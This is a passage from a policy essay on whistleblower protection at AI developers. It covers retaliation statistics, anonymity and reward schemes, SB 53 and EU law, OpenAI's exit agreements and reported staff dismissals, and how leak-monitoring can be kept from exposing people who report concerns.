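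Surveys give lower but inconsistent rates of retaliation. In a 2010 survey of federal employees by the US Merit Systems Protection Board, about a third of those who thought others had identified them as the source of a report said they had suffered reprisals or threats. Among Americans who had reported misconduct, the share who said they had suffered retaliation rose from about a fifth in 2013 to 44% in 2017 and 79% in 2020, according to surveys by the Ethics & Compliance Initiative, a US nonprofit, and its predecessor. The actual rate is unlikely to have nearly quadrupled in seven years, so changes in the survey itself probably explain much of the rise.

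None of these figures is a rate for people who report a superior. Evidence is mixed on whether reporting a powerful person is riskier. Rehg, Miceli and colleagues (2008) studied staff at a large US military base. Men with less power of their own reported more retaliation, but among women, retaliation was linked to the wrongdoer having less power.

Surveys of staff who have reported someone may also understate the risk of retaliation, because people who expect to lose their jobs often say nothing. If only those with a sympathetic boss speak up, retaliation will look rarer than it would be if everyone did.

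Individual cases are hard to judge from outside. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising child-safety concerns. OpenAI said that her departure was unrelated to those concerns and that she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch campaign for stronger whistleblower protection, but they are right that almost nobody could prove retaliation in a case like this.

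### Anonymity and rewards

NAVEX, a company that runs reporting hotlines, has found in recent years that investigators confirm roughly a third of anonymous reports and half of named ones. The lower rate isn't a good reason to refuse anonymous reports. If an anonymous channel brings a company 20 extra reports a year and it confirms seven, it has learned of seven problems it would otherwise have missed.

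Stubben and Welch (2020) studied more than a million reports from internal whistleblowing systems and found that companies with more reports later faced fewer lawsuits and paid less in settlements. This is only a correlation, and it may arise because better-run companies encourage more reports.

Anonymity also depends on how many people could have written the report. If only two other people know that a founder asked for a copy of the weights, and the board asks him about it the next morning, he will have a good idea who told them.

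*Information Escrows* (Ayres and Unkovic, 2012) proposes a partial solution. A third party keeps each report sealed until a second person reports the same individual, so nobody has to be the only accuser. Suppose each witness acts independently, with a 10% chance of reporting a leader alone but a 40% chance of reporting through escrow. With five witnesses, escrow raises the chance that the company receives any report from 41% to 66%. With two witnesses, it lowers the chance from 19% to 16%, because both have to file. Escrow would therefore work better for a pattern of behaviour that many people have seen than for a single request to two subordinates.

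There is fairly good evidence that rewards produce more reports. Under the US False Claims Act, people who expose fraud against the government can receive a share of the money it recovers. In their whistleblowing study, Dyck and colleagues found that employees exposed 41% of frauds in healthcare, where these rewards are often available, compared with 14% elsewhere. Healthcare differs from other industries in many ways, so rewards may not explain the whole gap. Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2021) isolated the effect of rewards better by studying court rulings that had made them more or less generous. Where rewards rose, people filed more cases and a larger share ended in settlements, which suggests that the extra reports weren't mostly baseless.

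In 2014, British financial regulators found no evidence that rewards increased the number or quality of reports, but they wrote before that study.

Rewards for whistleblowers would be harder to arrange at an AI developer, because they usually come out of a fine. California's SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation and gives whistleblowers none of the money. The Securities and Exchange Commission pays them at most 30% of what it collects. At that rate, a whistleblower would get up to $300,000 for one violation, much less than a senior researcher's shares may be worth.

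### What the law protects

SB 53 protects employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report to the state's attorney general, to a federal authority, to a manager above them, or to a colleague with similar duties who has the power to investigate. The report must concern either a violation of SB 53 or a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. Sayidali and colleagues criticise the danger test as too narrow, because a catastrophic risk means more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

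The first test matters more for reports about senior insiders, because SB 53 requires large developers to follow their published safety frameworks. A tester who reports that the chief executive skipped a required safety evaluation wouldn't have to show that anyone might die. But an executive's assistant who saw the order to skip it probably isn't a covered employee, and would have to rely on California's general protection for people who report lawbreaking. SB 53 also doesn't protect employees who tell a journalist or an outside safety group.

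Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting process, give the whistleblower monthly updates and share reports with officers and directors every quarter. If a report accuses an officer or director, the company must not share it with that person. But the law doesn't specify who investigates a chief executive, so the investigator could be someone the chief executive can fire.

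The European Union's whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. The directive also protects contractors and former staff, lets people report directly to the authorities, and makes an employer prove that a dismissal wasn't retaliation. The EU's AI Office has accepted anonymous, encrypted reports since November 2025. A researcher in San Francisco could report there, though European law might not help her much if her American employer dismissed her.

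No US federal law specifically protects people who give AI safety warnings. The federal law that covers reports of a "substantial and specific" danger applies only to government employees. Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act would extend that standard to AI companies. In June 2026, he and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical text as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Both were still proposals when Sayidali and colleagues wrote in August.

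Some narrower federal laws already apply. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects staff of listed companies who report securities fraud, which would become relevant to Anthropic if it sells shares to the public. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 lets people disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of law. This partly settles the conflict between secrecy and reporting, but it may not cover reports about an unsafe model, which isn't necessarily illegal.

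### Who hears a complaint about the chief executive?

| Route | Who receives the report | If it concerns the chief executive |
|---|---|---|
| Manager or security team | Company staff | They work for him |
| Internal process under SB 53 | People the company chooses | He must not get the quarterly report, but may outrank the investigator |
| Anthropic's process for breaches of its safety policy (2025 version) | Responsible Scaling Officer | The policy promised a route to the board only for complaints about the officer |
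| California's attorney general | State officials | He has no authority over them |
| EU AI Office | European officials | He has no authority over them |

Officials are the most independent recipients of a report, but they may know little about the technology and can take months to act. A board committee could act faster, as long as the chief executive doesn't sit on it.

In a 2024 letter from the Office of Senator Brian Schatz, five US senators asked OpenAI to describe its whistleblower channels, including "to whom those channels report". That question is worth asking of every developer. In mid-2025, the Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI was the only one of the seven companies it assessed to have published its full whistleblowing policy. OpenAI published the policy after a scandal about its treatment of departing staff.

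### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024, Vox reported that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or mention that the agreement existed. Those who refused could lose their vested equity, a share in the company's value that they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, the researcher who later spoke out about Bing's test in India, refused to sign and put nearly $2 million at risk, according to Sayidali and colleagues.

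Sam Altman apologised, said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, and wrote, "I did not know this was happening and I should have." Vox then reported that company documents he had signed gave OpenAI broad power to take equity back. He may not have read them closely, but his signature makes it harder to treat the clause as a junior lawyer's mistake.

OpenAI backed down within days, telling former employees that it wouldn't cancel their equity and releasing most of them from their promise not to criticise it. That July, whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission that other OpenAI agreements had required staff to give up their right to rewards for whistleblowing and to get permission before talking to regulators. OpenAI said its policies protected employees' right to make such disclosures.

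The threat could work without being carried out, since an employee who signed because of it would have stayed silent anyway. People also faced it just when they could otherwise speak most freely, because a chief executive can't dismiss someone who has already left.

Thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind responded with an open letter in June 2024, which VentureBeat's *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety* reproduces. They asked companies to stop enforcing such agreements and to set up a way for staff to contact the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation anonymously. OpenAI replied that it already had an anonymous hotline.

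### The dismissals of October 2026

On 1 October 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three people for breaking its rules on accessing and handling sensitive information. According to *OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers accused of sharing confidential material* (Riley, 2026), the Wall Street Journal reported that they were safety researchers who had allegedly shared confidential material with an outside safety organisation.

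The three were Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to examine the incident independently. Wang was a programme manager on the safety team.

Korbak, Balesni and Wang gave different accounts of why OpenAI fired them. Korbak said OpenAI told him it was because of how he communicated with METR, and put nothing in writing. Balesni said OpenAI told him he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations, implying that he had leaked company secrets, which he denies. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports Wang's explanation that she had accessed an executive's email. Wang said the company had given her that access for recruiting, and that the IT department never removed it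 even though she had asked.

OpenAI said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It told NPR that each of the three researchers had broken its policies more than once, and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluator (*Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). It also shared an internal memo in which a research leader agreed with the researchers' safety recommendations and wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns."

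Later reports, which both sides could use to support their case, said that OpenAI had checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages turned on in their Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*). Greenblatt was then at Redwood Research, a safety organisation that OpenAI had allowed to examine records of the attack.

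In OpenAI's view, people with unusually sensitive access went outside approved channels and used a setting that destroys the record. Permission to discuss one incident with METR wouldn't cover everything else they knew. The company also had reason to worry about leaks, because staff found a recording device in an executive meeting room that same week. It may have withheld details to protect the information involved or to prepare for a lawsuit.

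The researchers see the rules as a pretext. They had helped outsiders investigate an embarrassing failure, METR published its findings in late August, and they lost their jobs about a month later. Many people leave disappearing messages on for ordinary privacy, and talking to METR was Korbak's job. Whatever OpenAI intended, the researchers say the dismissals have made their former colleagues afraid to speak.

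Both readings could be partly right. A company can discover a real breach and punish it more harshly because the person has been a nuisance. The best test would be how OpenAI treated other employees who did the same things, but that isn't public. It also isn't known what information the three allegedly shared, whether a written rule forbade disappearing messages, on what terms OpenAI saw the phones, or whether anyone whose decisions METR had examined helped choose the punishment. METR declined to comment on the dismissals.

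Twenty House Democrats asked OpenAI some of these questions in a letter dated 29 October and set a deadline of 13 November. Constantin says they also asked whether the company had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups.

The three had by then taken their case to OpenAI's own overseers, in a letter to the board's Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026). The board committee is more independent of the chief executive than the Safety Advisory Group, whose members he or his designate appoints.

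Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher at OpenAI, said HR gave him a formal warning for sending the board a memo about weak security, a claim discussed in thezvi's *OpenAI #8*. OpenAI dismissed him in April 2024 over alleged leaks, and he later said the reason was a safety document he had shared with outside researchers. OpenAI has said that the concerns he raised didn't lead to his dismissal. If his account of the warning is right, the warning is more worrying than the dismissal, because staff should be able to send the board a security memo safely.

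### The limits of monitoring staff

A developer can't protect its secrets without watching its staff to some extent. *Workplace Surveillance and Insider Threat Risk Management* (Gelman, Hastings and colleagues, 2026) reviews 120 sources on how far employers may go in monitoring staff. It accepts that catching insiders is a legitimate purpose, but argues that employers should collect only the information a particular risk requires.

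American law on monitoring employees varies by state. New York requires employers to give staff written notice before monitoring their electronic communications. Maine's 2026 law also requires notice, and lets employees refuse to give employers access to their personal accounts. Illinois has for years barred employers from demanding such access. In one New York case, a court found that a company had broken federal law by reading an employee's personal email without permission, and stopped it from using the emails as evidence.

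California also limits when employers can ask for personal accounts and messages, but allows requests for material they reasonably believe is relevant to a misconduct investigation. Whether that exception covered OpenAI's check of the phones depends on facts that aren't public.

Monitoring can harm people even when it breaks no secrecy rule. The clothing chain H&M kept notes on German employees' health and family problems, and managers used them in decisions about those employees. The practice was discovered when a fault exposed the files to the rest of the company, and a regulator fined H&M about €35 million. Data that one manager collects for security can also help another manager retaliate against an employee.

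Too much monitoring can also hide the people it is supposed to find. Suppose a developer has 5,000 staff, of whom five are leaking secrets and 50 have good reason to talk to outside safety evaluators. A tool flags 80% of each group and 1% of everyone else. It produces about 93 alerts, of which four are for leakers and 40 are for staff with good reason to talk to evaluators. If the alerts go to an executive under investigation, he can see the names of most of the staff who might be talking to the investigators.

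Gelman and colleagues recommend limiting the signals to behaviour at work and leaving out personality traits and private activities. They also think telling staff about monitoring could reduce careless mistakes, though they didn't test this. A determined insider might move to a channel the company can't monitor.

### Catching leaks without catching reporters

A company can investigate leaks and still protect people who report concerns if it separates the power to stop a leak from the power to punish the suspect. Security staff should be able to suspend anyone's access within minutes, but dismissal can wait for a review. A developer could require a board committee to approve the dismissal of anyone who has filed a safety report or works with outside evaluators. The committee would first read the reasons in writing and compare them with past cases. If the person did leak secrets, the delay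 would cost the company little more than two weeks' salary.

The investigators also need to be independent of everyone accused in the staff member's report. At Trenchant, Peter Williams oversaw the inquiry into his own thefts. An outside law firm hired by the board did better at Uber. But a board that sides with the chief executive can choose a friendly firm, so boards should publish who chose the investigators and what the investigators were asked to examine.

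Approved outside recipients would help with cases like Korbak's. The company could name people at METR or a similar group, list the kinds of information staff may share with them, and provide a secure channel that keeps a record. Staff would then not need disappearing messages, and someone accused of saying too much could cite a rule. The recipients would need the right to take a concern to the board without management's permission.

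Each approved recipient is another person who could leak, though recipients usually wouldn't need to see weights or training methods to handle a concern about an executive's exceptions or orders. Management might also approve only people it expects to be lenient. The board could guard against this by approving every addition to the list and every removal.

Better access controls would prevent some disputes. If Wang's account is right, her permission to read the executive's inbox outlasted the work she needed it for. If it had expired automatically, the dispute over whether she was spying would not have arisen.

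The company should also keep the reporting channel out of its general monitoring. An outside provider could run it, so that no company administrator could see who had opened the form. If leak investigators wanted to search the messages of an employee whose report was still open, they could first ask permission from someone whom neither the accused nor the head of security can dismiss.

None of this would work well at a company whose founder controls the board, because the committee, the investigators and the approved recipients would all ultimately depend on the founder. Staff there would do better to go straight to the attorney general or the AI Office, ideally after talking to a lawyer, and to disclose only what the law allows.
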